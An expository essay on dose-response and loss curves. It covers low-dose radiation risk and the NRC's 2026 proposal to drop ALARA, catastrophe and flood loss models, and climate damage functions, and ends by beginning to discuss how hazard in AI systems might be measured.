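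If infection requires two successful microbes instead of one, the dose-response curve changes shape. The probability of infection becomes 1 − e^(−rd)(1 + rd), which is about (rd)²/2 at low doses, so halving a low dose cuts the risk to about a quarter.

The tolerance and one-hit explanations also predict different results from a second dose, so repeating the dose can distinguish them when a single-dose experiment can't. Suppose the first dose makes half of a group ill and has no lasting effects on the other half. If tolerances are fixed, the same dose a month later harms none of those who escaped, because they have already tolerated it. If harm depends on chance hits, half of them fall ill.

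### Extrapolating to low doses

Suppose the excess risk is 10% at dose 100, and a million people each receive dose 1. A straight line from zero through that point gives each person an excess risk of 0.1% and predicts 1,000 cases. A quadratic curve divides the risk by 100² instead of 100 and predicts 10 cases. A straight line that starts from a threshold at dose 10 predicts none.

An experiment on 1,000 rats at dose 50 could probably distinguish the linear curve from the quadratic, but not from the threshold. The linear curve predicts that 5% of the rats would fall ill at that dose, the quadratic 2.5% and the threshold 4.4%. Ruling out the linear prediction at dose 1 would take about 3,000 rats, even if none fell ill for another reason.

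A small rise in illness is hard to detect because people also fall ill for other reasons. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood), according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. A study would need about 2.5 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 20.1%.

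Background illness can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose the cause of the background cases works through the same process as the chemical and is equivalent to a dose of 10 that everyone already receives. A quadratic curve refitted to the same observation now predicts 175 cases instead of 10, because the additional dose starts where the curve is already rising. The threshold curve predicts 1,000, because everyone is already at the threshold. This is one of the better arguments for using a straight line at low doses, but it depends on the background and the new dose acting in the same way, which researchers have to establish for each hazard.

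### Average dose and average risk

Real populations don't receive one uniform dose. To calculate their risk, the analyst works out the risk at each dose and averages over the people who receive it:

population risk = Σ (share of people at dose dᵢ) × P(dᵢ)

If the dose-response curve is a straight line through zero, the population's average risk equals the risk at the average dose, so only the total dose matters. The two usually differ when the line is curved. If half of the million people receive nothing and the other half receive dose 2, the average dose is still 1, but the quadratic curve predicts 20 cases instead of 10. The average of d² is the square of the average dose plus the variance, so under the quadratic curve, a more unequal distribution with the same average dose causes more harm.

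A curve that flattens has the opposite effect. In the one-hit example with r = 0.01, everyone who swallows 100 microbes has a 63% chance of infection. If half of them swallow 200 and the rest swallow none, the average chance falls to 43%.

In an extreme case, 10,000 of the million people receive dose 100 and the rest receive nothing. The average dose is still 1, but all three curves now predict 1,000 cases. They agree because everyone receives either no dose or the dose the experiment tested. An analyst who knows only the average dose can't tell this situation from the one in which the predictions ranged from zero to 1,000.

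### The benchmark dose

Regulators can put off choosing between curves by using a benchmark dose. This is the dose at which the fitted curve reaches a modest response within the range of the data, often an extra risk of 10%. They normally work from its lower confidence limit to allow for sampling error.

In the example, the benchmark dose is 100 for all three curves. Suppose its lower limit is 60. For an effect presumed to have a threshold, regulators might divide 60 by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives a limit of 0.6. For a carcinogen that may have no threshold, they can draw a straight line from the lower limit to zero, which gives up to 1,667 cases per million people at dose 1.

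The older method uses the highest tested dose with no statistically significant effect. That dose has to be one the toxicologist chose to test, and a small, insensitive experiment tends to make a chemical look safer. The benchmark dose avoids both problems, but the two factors of 10 and the straight line are still assumptions about what happens at doses below those tested.

### The atomic-bomb survivors

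Radiation protection has the largest body of human evidence on this question. The gray (Gy) measures the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of body tissue, and one gray is one joule per kilogram. The sievert (Sv) also adjusts for how damaging each type of radiation is. For gamma rays, which matter most here, one gray is about one sievert.

The Life Span Study follows people who survived the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers set it up in 1958, using a survey from Japan's 1950 census (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025, *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation*). They enrolled survivors who had been within 2.5 kilometres of the point below the explosion, and compared them with people who had been farther away or outside the city. After two expansions the study had 120,321 members, and researchers have lost track of only 0.07% of them.

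Survivors weren't wearing radiation badges, so the researchers had to reconstruct their doses. Interviewers asked them where they had been, what stood between them and the bomb, and whether they had been sitting or standing. Teams at the Nevada Test Site measured how much radiation Japanese-style wooden houses blocked. The estimates exclude fallout and other residual radiation, which Kamiya and colleagues believe added much less. About 80% of cohort members received less than 100 milligrays, and only 2% received 1,000 milligrays or more.

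To estimate the effect, researchers usually multiply two terms, as in *Effect of follow-up period on minimal-significant dose in the atomic-bomb survivor studies*:

cancer rate = background rate × (1 + excess relative risk)

If the excess relative risk is 0.5 per Gy, a dose of 100 mGy raises the cancer rate by 5%, and 10 mGy raises it by 0.5%.

Among the survivors, excess risk of solid cancers has generally risen linearly with dose, while excess risk of leukaemia has followed a linear-quadratic curve, αd + βd², where d is the dose. One explanation for such a curve is that a single track of radiation sometimes does the damage alone (the linear term) and sometimes two tracks must hit the same target (the quadratic term). Recent analyses show possible upward curvature for solid cancers too, which Kamiya and colleagues suggest may come from combining cancers that respond differently. If the curvature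 is real, a straight line fitted to the whole dose range overstates the risk at low doses.

The study has weaknesses that a larger sample wouldn't fix. It misses everyone who died in the first five years, and those who survived that period may have been unusually robust. The survivors also received their doses within seconds, whereas a nuclear worker accumulates a dose over a career. If the body can repair some of the damage between small doses, the survivors' risk per gray may overstate the risk to workers. Radiation scientists often divide it by a correction factor for this reason, but they disagree about how large the factor should be.

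### The nuclear workers

Studies of workers test the question more directly. The largest early study, of 407,391 workers in 15 countries, found an excess relative risk of 0.97 per Sv for all cancers. But *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* recounts that the estimate fell and was no longer statistically significant when researchers excluded Canadian workers, whose dose records were uncertain. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018), a later analysis of the British register, followed 167,003 workers and found an excess relative risk of 0.28 per Sv for deaths from all cancers except leukaemia.

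The International Nuclear Workers Study, INWORKS, pools records from France, Britain and the United States. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, report on 309,932 workers, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers. Most had worn badges that recorded their doses. The researchers compared workers of the same country, age, sex, birth period and social class, among other things, and counted only doses received at least ten years earlier, to give a cancer time to develop. They estimated an excess of 0.52 per Gy over the full range of doses, and then repeated the analysis for lower ranges:

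| Cumulative dose | Excess relative rate per Gy | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| 0–200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| 0–100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| 0–50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| 0–20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

The worker data show no sign that slow exposure is safer. The estimated risk per dose for workers across the full dose range is higher than the 0.32 per Sv found in male survivors exposed at ages 20 to 60, though the margins of error overlap. An earlier review, *Is cancer risk of radiation workers larger than expected?* (Jacob, Rühm and colleagues, 2009), estimated that the risk per dose in slowly exposed groups was 1.21 times that in comparable survivors, with a 90% interval from 0.51 to 1.90. That interval is compatible with slow exposure either halving the risk per dose or increasing it.

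The slope in INWORKS also appears steeper at low doses, the opposite of what upward curvature in the survivors would suggest. The evidence for this steeper slope is weak, because a straight line fits the full range reasonably well and adding a curved term improves the fit only slightly (p = 0.11). Below 20 mGy, the interval is wide enough to include both a protective effect and a large harmful one.

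The average worker in the study received about 18 mGy, which at 0.52 per Gy raises the rate of death from solid cancer by only about 1%. A small difference in smoking between workers with high and low doses could produce an effect of that size, and the study had no individual smoking records. Richardson and colleagues therefore checked chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low-dose radiation isn't known to, and found little association with dose. Leaving out lung cancer reduced the estimate only to 0.46 per Gy. These checks make smoking an unlikely explanation for the whole effect.

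The excess was 0.20 per Gy among workers hired before 1958 and 1.22 among those hired later. Richardson and colleagues point out that early badges were less accurate and that such subgroups may differ in other ways. Still, a sixfold difference makes it hard to treat 0.52 as a universal constant. A study of workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant where doses were much higher and less certain, found a slope a quarter to a third of that in INWORKS.

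### Is there a threshold?

The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero. The biological case for it is that a single radiation track can damage DNA and that cells don't repair every break correctly. There would be a threshold only if repair were perfect at low doses or a single track could not cause harm. Cells also have later defences against tumours, but the Commission's staff argued in 2012 that there is no reason to expect these to work differently on radiation-induced tumours than on spontaneous ones. The background argument above then applies, because any additional damage adds to a process already under way.

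Critics answer that the survivors' dose-response curve isn't a straight line. *A message to Fukushima* argues that it turns down at high doses, fits a linear-quadratic form better at middle doses, and shows no significant effect at low ones. The downturn at high doses is weak evidence about low doses, because a one-hit curve also bends at the top and is almost straight at the bottom. The linear-quadratic fit is a more serious objection, but that curve still has no threshold. At low doses, a real but small effect would often fail to reach significance. In survivor data up to 2003, the lowest dose range with a significant effect on solid cancer deaths was about 0–150 mGy. In INWORKS, the estimate is clearly positive for 0–50 mGy.

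Some critics go further and claim that low doses are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. They cite regions with high natural radiation and low cancer rates. But *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* acknowledges that many of these regions are at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. It also describes Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon (a radioactive gas), which had unusually few deaths from lung cancer. When researchers later compared residents by the radon level in their homes, they found no difference in lung cancer.

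The critics have a stronger case when they say that nobody has confirmed the straight line at very low doses. If a million people each received 1 mGy, a slope of 0.52 per Gy would add roughly 100 deaths to the 200,000 expected from solid cancers. Chance alone would make that total vary by about 400 either way. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, accepts that studies of disease rates generally can't show whether there is a risk at a few tens of millisieverts or less.

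### The American rule after 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission admitted this uncertainty when it wrote its current rules in 1991. It adopted the linear model "as a policy matter", because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. In 2015 it received three petitions, based partly on hormesis, to abandon the model, and denied them in 2021. The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* lists the National Academy of Sciences, the National Cancer Institute and the Environmental Protection Agency among the model's supporters.

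In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Commission to reconsider the linear model and to consider fixed limits instead. The order also covered the principle built on the model, that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even when they are already under the legal limit. If harm is proportional to dose, every reduction prevents some harm, though it may not be worth the cost. If harm began only above a known threshold, reducing doses already below it would achieve nothing.

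The Commission kept the linear model in its proposed rule, published in July 2026, because it had found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no alternative ready for use in regulation. It also cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. The limit for workers is 50 mSv a year, so a worker at the limit would be well above any such threshold.

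But the Commission proposed to drop ALARA. It argued that operators and inspectors had neglected the word "reasonably" and pursued tiny reductions at great expense. Under the proposed rule, specific precautions would apply as doses approach the limits. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a rule that tells drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit. In a draft estimate, the Commission put industry's savings from the whole rule at about $9.5 million a year, though it said it could not quantify everything.

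Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists agrees with the Commission about the science but opposes its proposal to drop ALARA. In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), he says the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. The proposal keeps the basic annual limits at 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, but it would let operators apply for higher public limits case by case and let some workers exceed the annual limit if their total over several years stays low enough. The comment period closed on 31 August 2026, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the Energy Department has already stopped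 using ALARA.

Lyman and the Commission can accept the same risk function and still disagree about the rule, because the function doesn't determine how much money a small reduction in risk is worth.

### Why the line is defensible

The linear model has survived these challenges partly because radiation dose is a physical quantity. A gray is the same amount of energy per kilogram in Hiroshima as in a French power station, so researchers could check one population's dose-response slope against another's. An experiment on AI might count an hour with a chatbot as a dose, but the content of that hour can vary.

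Knowledge of the mechanism mattered just as much, because the survivors' data alone would fit several curves. What biologists know about DNA damage makes some of those curves more plausible at doses too low for anyone to count the cases. Controlled experiments, including those on animals given known doses and on houses irradiated in Nevada, provided data that the human studies couldn't. Cohorts of more than 100,000 people, followed for decades, then narrowed the range of doses that required extrapolation.

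Researchers still disagree about the shape of the radiation dose-response curve below about 100 mGy and about how much difference it makes to receive a dose slowly. The average nuclear worker's career total is below 20 mGy, a range where direct evidence doesn't show whether the effect is harmful.

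## Loss curves for natural hazards and climate change

Floods and earthquakes leave damage that people can see and price. Engineers can record it house by house after a disaster, whereas radiation researchers have to look for a slight rise in a common disease. Insurers use these records in catastrophe models, which estimate how much a region could lose to a hazard and how often. Climate economists need a loss curve for the whole planet and have to guess much of it.

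### Inside a catastrophe model

The Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) divides a catastrophe model into four modules. The hazard module lists possible events, along with each event's frequency and its intensity at every site. The exposure module lists the buildings and people at those sites, and the vulnerability module contains the loss curves. The financial module then calculates how much money each party would lose.

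Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* describes how an insurer uses a catastrophe model. The insurer enters every policy it has sold, with the building's location, age, material, height and replacement cost. The model runs each event in its catalogue against each policy and produces a table of losses by event. Ranking those losses by size gives the exceedance curve, which shows the annual probability of losing at least a given amount.

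Suppose a town has 100 houses by a river and 300 more on a street half a metre higher, and each would cost $200,000 to rebuild. The loss curve says that a house loses 20% of its value in half a metre of water, 30% in one metre, 40% in a metre and a half and 50% in two metres. The catalogue contains three floods:

| Rate per year | Depth by the river | Depth on the upper street | Loss | Annual chance of a flood at least this costly |
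|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 m | dry | $4 million | 6.0% |
| 0.01 | 1 m | 0.5 m | $18 million | 1.2% |
| 0.002 | 2 m | 1.5 m | $34 million | 0.2% |

In the middle flood, the riverside houses lose 30% of $20 million and the upper street loses 20% of $60 million, for a total of $18 million. Floods at least that costly occur at a rate of 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012 per year. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.012), or about 1.2%.

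The expected annual loss is each event's loss weighted by its rate:

expected annual loss = Σ λᵢ × Lᵢ

where λᵢ is the annual rate of event i and Lᵢ is the loss it causes. For the town this is 0.05 × 4 + 0.01 × 18 + 0.002 × 34 = 0.448, or $448,000 a year. A riverside house accounts for $2,800 of that and a house on the upper street for only $560. Exposure is a plain multiplier within each street but not for the town as a whole, because a hundred new houses would add five times as much expected loss by the river as they would uphill.

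The average helps an insurer set premiums, but it doesn't show how much money the insurer needs in a bad year. Insurers use the exceedance curve for that. NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators, explains that the curve has two versions. One counts only the costliest event of each year, and the other counts the year's total losses. If the two smaller floods hit the town in the same year, the loss for that year is $18 million in the first version and $22 million in the second.

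Exceedance curves for different regions can't be added together the way average losses can. Suppose two regions each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing $100 million. Together they lose $2 million a year on average, but the chance that they lose $200 million in one year is only 0.01%.

When modellers have maps of only a few floods, they can estimate the average annual loss from the area under the exceedance curve. RiskScape's *Hazard-based probabilistic models*, a guide to risk-modelling software, gives an example with losses of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 at annual exceedance probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Joining the points with straight lines gives two slices of $495 each. Rarer floods add a final slice of $100 if we assume that none costs more than $100,000, and the total is $1,090 a year.

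Drawing straight lines between the points assumes a shape for the curve. A smooth curve on which the loss equals $100 divided by the probability passes through the same three points, but the area under it between the first and last points is $461 instead of $990. If that curve continued indefinitely to rarer events, each tenfold drop in probability would add another $230, and the average loss would be infinite. The loss on a house can't be much more than its value, so its owner can safely cap the curve. Climate economists have long disputed whether they can also cap the losses from climate change.

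### Buildings in earthquakes

For earthquakes, the loss curve usually starts with a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a building suffers at least a certain degree of damage. OpenQuake's *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, documentation for open-source earthquake software, calls the lognormal form the most widely used in earthquake engineering:

P(damage at intensity x) = Φ(ln(x/θ)/β)

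Here θ is the intensity at which half the buildings are damaged, β is the spread, and Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. This is the probit model from toxicology, with shaking in place of dose. If θ is 0.6 g (g is the acceleration of gravity) and β is 0.5, then at 0.3 g the term in brackets is ln(0.5)/0.5 = −1.39, and about 8% of a bell curve lies below that point.

| Ground shaking | Probability of damage | Effect of the last doubling |
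|---|---|---|
| 0.15 g | 0.3% | – |
| 0.3 g | 8% | × 30 |
| 0.6 g | 50% | × 6 |
| 1.2 g | 92% | × 1.8 |

Doubling the hazard can therefore multiply the probability of damage by thirty or by less than two, depending on the starting point.

To convert probabilities into financial losses, the engineer needs a curve for each degree of damage. Suppose the curve above describes damage that costs at least 20% of a building's value, and a second curve with a median of 1.2 g describes collapse, which costs all of it. At 0.6 g, 42% of buildings need repairs and 8% collapse, for an average loss of 17%. At 1.2 g, the share needing repairs is still 42%, but 50% collapse and the average loss is 58%.

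Engineers can estimate these medians without waiting for an earthquake. OpenQuake's *Fragility Models* sets the threshold for "complete" damage, at or near collapse, at the point where the structure reaches its ultimate displacement. The threshold is measured as how far each floor shifts sideways relative to the one below, divided by the storey's height, and it follows from the building's design and materials.

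The spread β is harder to interpret. The US Army engineers' research centre, ERDC, describes the fragility curve as a step for systems that are brittle or very well understood, and as an S-shape for elastic or poorly understood ones. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 brings the curve close to a step, with the probability of damage rising from 3% at 0.5 g to 97% at 0.72 g. A gentle slope may therefore mean that buildings differ, or only that engineers don't know where the step is.

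This distinction can change the exceedance curve even when the average stays the same. Suppose an earthquake shakes 1,000 houses at 0.6 g. If the houses vary widely in strength, about 500 are damaged. If they all share one design whose strength nobody has measured, the expected number is still 500, but probably either nearly all of them are damaged or nearly none are.

### Depth of water

Flood modellers use depth-damage curves, like the invented one for the town, to estimate the share of a building's value lost at each depth of water. In 2020 Oliver Wing and colleagues compared the curves used in the United States with more than two million claims to the National Flood Insurance Program and found a poor match. Losses didn't always rise with depth, and at a given depth they tended to be either small or close to total.

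A loss curve can predict a town's total damage correctly while being wrong for every house. If one metre of water reduces the value of half the houses by 10% and the other half by 90%, a curve that shows a 50% loss is off by 40 percentage points for each house. The total will also be wrong if the mix of houses changes, as with the factory's average injury rate. A curve based only on depth leaves out how fast the water moved, how long it stayed and what was in it.

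The claims are also a problem for RiskScape's method of calculating the average loss, which requires every exposed building to lose more in a rarer flood. Modellers can replace the single curve with a spread of losses at each depth. Even if the curves did badly in this test, modellers had two million claims for testing them and fitting better ones.

### A damage function for the planet

Climate economists use a damage function to convert a rise in the world's average temperature into a share of lost consumption. The best known belongs to DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus that compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. In the 2008 version, warming of T degrees leaves this share of what people would otherwise have consumed:

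1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, keeps this formula for small temperature changes and adds a term that takes over at large ones:

1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

Subtracting each result from one gives the loss:

| Warming | Loss, Nordhaus's form | Loss, Weitzman's form |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 °C | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
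| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50.0% |
| 12 °C | 25.6% | 99.0% |

The first row uses the warming that Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* reports for 2025. At that level the two forms differ by less than 0.01% of consumption, which is too little to detect in measurements of global losses. At 6 °C they differ sixfold. Toxicologists face a similar problem when they extrapolate down to low doses, where harm approaches zero, but economists have to extrapolate up towards catastrophic losses.

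Weitzman derived the exponent of 6.754 from two guesses, that half of consumption would remain at 6 °C and 1% at 12 °C. For the curve to pass through both points, the new term has to grow about 108-fold when the temperature doubles, and 2^6.754 is about 108. He acknowledges that "all damage functions are made up—especially for extreme situations," and adds that Nordhaus never meant the quadratic for high temperatures.

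Weitzman has reasons for guessing high. In one survey, 52 experts expected warming of about 6 °C to trigger three out of five major tipping points, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. At 11 or 12 °C, more than half of today's population would live in places where heat and humidity could at times kill a person in about six hours. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) points out that the quadratic puts the loss at 10 °C at only 19%. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, people would then be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. The physical evidence makes such a small loss hard to believe, but it doesn't imply a loss of 50% at 6 °C either.

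Even the choice to express damage as a share of consumption affects how deep the recommended emission cuts are. This form assumes that a richer world can make up for the heat by consuming more, which is reasonable if warming mainly raises food prices and the demand for air conditioning. If warming mainly destroys species and health, extra consumption is a poor substitute, and it makes more sense to subtract the damage directly from welfare. Weitzman reports that the subtractive form leads to much deeper recommended cuts, even with no uncertainty about the temperature.

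### The race in the tail

Nobody knows how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles and stays doubled, a quantity called climate sensitivity. Weitzman compares three probability distributions that all put a 50% chance on a sensitivity above 3 °C and a 15% chance on one above 4.5 °C. For a sensitivity above 10 °C, the thin-tailed normal distribution gives a probability of less than one in a million, while the fat-tailed Pareto gives 1.4%. Under the Pareto, each doubling of the threshold cuts the probability of exceeding it to about an eighth.

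A rare outcome matters to the expected loss if damage grows faster than probability shrinks, which Weitzman describes as a race. If damage follows the quadratic function, even the fat-tailed distribution adds little to the expected loss, because the worst outcomes aren't damaging enough.

He then works out what share of consumption it would be worth giving up, starting now and continuing forever, to avoid all the effects of 750 parts per million of greenhouse gases (the pre-industrial level was 280). Median warming at that concentration is 4.3 °C. In the base case, the damage arrives after 150 years, warming can't exceed 18 °C, and its probability follows a lognormal distribution, which has a moderately fat tail. He also needs a value for risk aversion, η, which determines how much more a dollar is worth to people who have less. With η = 3, a dollar is worth eight times as much to someone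 whose consumption has halved.

| Assumption | Share worth giving up |
|---|---|
| Base case | 42% |
| Quadratic damage | about 0% |
| Thin tail | 19% |
| Fat tail | 73% |
| Warming capped at 12 °C | 9% |
| Warming capped at 24 °C | 62% |
| η = 2 | 12% |
| η = 4 | 78% |

Every row except the first changes one assumption. With Nordhaus's preferences instead, which give less weight to future welfare and have η = 2, the 42% falls to about 1%. The model is deliberately crude, with all the damage arriving at once, but a more realistic timetable wouldn't show which damage function or which tail is correct.

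Weitzman had earlier proved a more extreme result, the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009). The argument starts from the fact that uncertainty about a distribution fattens its tail. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a quantity has a standard deviation of 1. An outcome 6 above the mean then has a probability of one in a billion. If the forecaster thinks the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the probability rises to about one in 1,500. With no firm upper limit on the standard deviation, the tail becomes fat, and it stays fat even with past data because extreme events are too rare to appear in them.

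In the second step, the value of a dollar is proportional to 1/c^η, where c is consumption and η is risk aversion, assumed constant. If η = 3, a fall in consumption to 1% of its ordinary level makes a dollar a million times more valuable. A one-in-a-million chance of such a fall therefore adds as much to the average value of a dollar as the ordinary outcome does. If consumption can fall towards zero and the tail is fat enough, the average is infinite, and society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

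In the draft reply *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) argues that the loss from zero consumption should be enormous but finite. If utility fell without limit as consumption neared zero, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit. He rejects this implication because people tolerate tiny chances of catastrophe.

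Nordhaus also argues that climate sensitivity has an upper limit. Antarctic ice cores covering 400,000 years show that temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. Because warming itself releases carbon dioxide, the slope between them overstates the gas's effect on temperature and so gives an upper bound. He gets about 11 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide and suggests cutting the distribution off at around 12 °C. He also criticises Weitzman for averaging the upper percentiles of 22 studies, because combining independent studies should narrow the range.

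Nordhaus estimated the tail of consumption itself from economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He fitted a curve on which the chance of consumption falling below c shrinks like cᵃ, so a larger a means a thinner tail. He found a = 4.2 for all declines above about 15%, and 2.4, with a margin of 0.75, for those above 70%. He concluded that the tail was too thin for the dismal theorem to hold unless η was at least 4.

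That conclusion looks too strong. Nordhaus sets the limit on η at a + 1, but his formula requires the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent of the cumulative curve he fitted. The average is therefore finite only if η is below a, and η = 3 lies between his two estimates. His most extreme observations also all come from Liberia. A ruined country can trade with its neighbours or receive their aid, which a ruined planet could not do.

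Nordhaus's limit on climate sensitivity rules out an infinite expected loss, but the tail still affects the result. At 750 parts per million, a sensitivity of 12 °C means warming of about 17 °C, which is close to the 18 °C cap in Weitzman's base case. The 42% in the table is therefore nearly compatible with Nordhaus's limit. Nordhaus has a category for this, weak tail dominance, in which the answer is finite but depends heavily on rare events. Weitzman later described the theorem as a limiting result whose main value is to "serve as a warning flag".

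Nordhaus also argues that a possible outcome should influence a policy decision only if the policy could affect it. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, their contribution to expected loss is no reason to prefer one policy to another. Dethier argues that the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities an adviser should consider. That seems right, since neither has much evidence for temperatures above 6 °C.

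### The retracted estimate

Other economists estimate climate damage from records of weather and economic growth instead of choosing a formula outright. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published such an estimate in *Nature* in April 2024. They related changes in temperature and rainfall to growth in regions within countries, while most earlier work had used national figures, according to the institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025).

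Their main estimate was that high emissions would leave the world's output in 2100 about 60% lower than without warming. That loss was around three times as large as other studies had found, according to *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto* in Il Bo Live, the University of Padua's magazine. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, built the results into its climate scenarios.

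In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study. The first traced much of the effect to faulty data for Uzbekistan. Correcting those data reduced the projected loss in 2100 from about 60% to 23%, in line with earlier work. The critics warned that they hadn't checked every other country. The second argued that neighbouring regions tend to have similar shocks, so the study had fewer independent observations than it assumed and its margins of error were too narrow.

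One country could matter so much because small differences in growth compound. Over 75 years, output ends up 23% lower if growth is 0.35 percentage points slower each year, and 60% lower if it is 1.2 points slower. The size of the loss also depends on whether heat reduces the level of output or its growth. If heat lowers output by 1% without affecting growth, output is still 1% lower after 50 years. If the same heat takes one percentage point off growth every year, output is about 39% lower. It is hard to tell a long-lasting effect on growth from a temporary one with only a few decades of noisy data.

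The researchers told Retraction Watch (2025) that they "broadly agree with the issues raised." They released a revised analysis the same month, which showed a smaller effect, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025). *Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper on 3 December. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says that they will submit a new version for peer review, and that in the revised analysis, damage by mid-century still exceeds the cost of cutting emissions.

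The central banks' network had only just updated its scenarios with the paper's estimates, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* recounts. The retraction removes one high estimate without showing that a low one is correct. In February 2026 the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published a report drawing on the opinions of 68 climate scientists. Its lead author, Jesse Abrams, says in Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026) that economic models understate the damage because they leave out thresholds and cascading failures. Climate scientists are well placed to judge whether an ice sheet might collapse, but not necessarily how much economic output would be lost if it did.

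### Many buildings, one planet

Engineers have better loss curves than climate economists mainly because buildings are numerous and disasters recur. One earthquake shakes thousands of houses at many intensities, and engineers can test the curve they fit to that damage against the next earthquake, perhaps in another country. Climate economists have only one case of global warming to study. They can compare hot and cool years in different regions, but when one region has a hot year, the rest of the world can still send food and money, and the year ends before people move away or change what they grow.

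A strong earthquake also provides data for places that haven't had one, as long as the buildings are similar. There is no comparable data for 6 °C of global warming, because no society has lived through it. The Earth was last about 10 °C warmer during the Eocene, some 34 to 55 million years ago, when alligators lived near the North Pole. Anyone estimating how severe the worst AI misuse could be has a similar shortage of past cases.

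When insurance claims are scarce, engineers can also use structural mechanics, because a wall of a given strength fails for the same reasons in any town. A global climate damage function has no comparable mechanism. It reduces the effects of local weather, farming, migration and politics to a single percentage loss at each global temperature, and the economy it describes will have changed by the time the warming occurs.

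Researchers can avoid some of these problems by estimating losses region by region soon after they occur. taz's *Teurer Klimawandel* (2026) reports on a study that did this for Europe's summer of 2026, based on how local weather had affected economic output in earlier years. The researchers estimated that heat, drought and flooding cost €112 billion, or about 0.66% of Europe's output. They think the true figure is higher, partly because they didn't count losses that spread through supply chains to regions with ordinary weather.

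## Measuring hazard in AI systems

Climate economists disagree about how much damage 6 °C of warming would do, but they all measure warming in degrees. AI has no agreed equivalent, so anyone who wants to draw a loss curve for it must first choose what to put on the horizontal axis. Candidates include test scores, indices that combine many scores, the length of task a model can complete, its progress through a simulated attack, and how often it does something its users didn't ask for. All of them measure something real, but nobody has established how any of them relates to harm.

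### Scales and shapes

Ordinal ranks such as NVIDIA's give only an order, while on a ratio scale, such as depth of water, one value can also be twice another. Interval scales fall between the two, where equal differences represent equal amounts but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as one from 20 °C to 30 °C, but 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C (in Fahrenheit, they are 68° and 50°).

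| Scale | Example | What an analyst can say about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Severity ranks | Whether it rises, and at which level it starts |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Also whether it rises in a straight line |
| Ratio | Depth of water | Also what happens when the hazard doubles |

Suppose we number three AI models 1, 2 and 3, from least to most skilled at hacking, and criminals who use them do $10 million, $20 million and $30 million of damage a year, respectively. A graph of damage against model number is a straight line. If we renumber the models 1, 2 and 4, their order is the same but the line bends. Calling a risk function linear is therefore meaningless when hazard is measured on an ordinal scale, which gives only the order. Developers can use the order to set capability thresholds for adding safeguards, but not to calculate how much the harm grows.

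### Benchmarks and the capability index

Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and report the percentage it gets right. This percentage is a ratio scale for counting tasks, so a model that scores 60% got twice as many right as one that scores 30%, but it isn't necessarily twice as capable. If the benchmark's makers replace some easy tasks with hard ones, both scores fall and the ratio between them can change, even though the models are the same.

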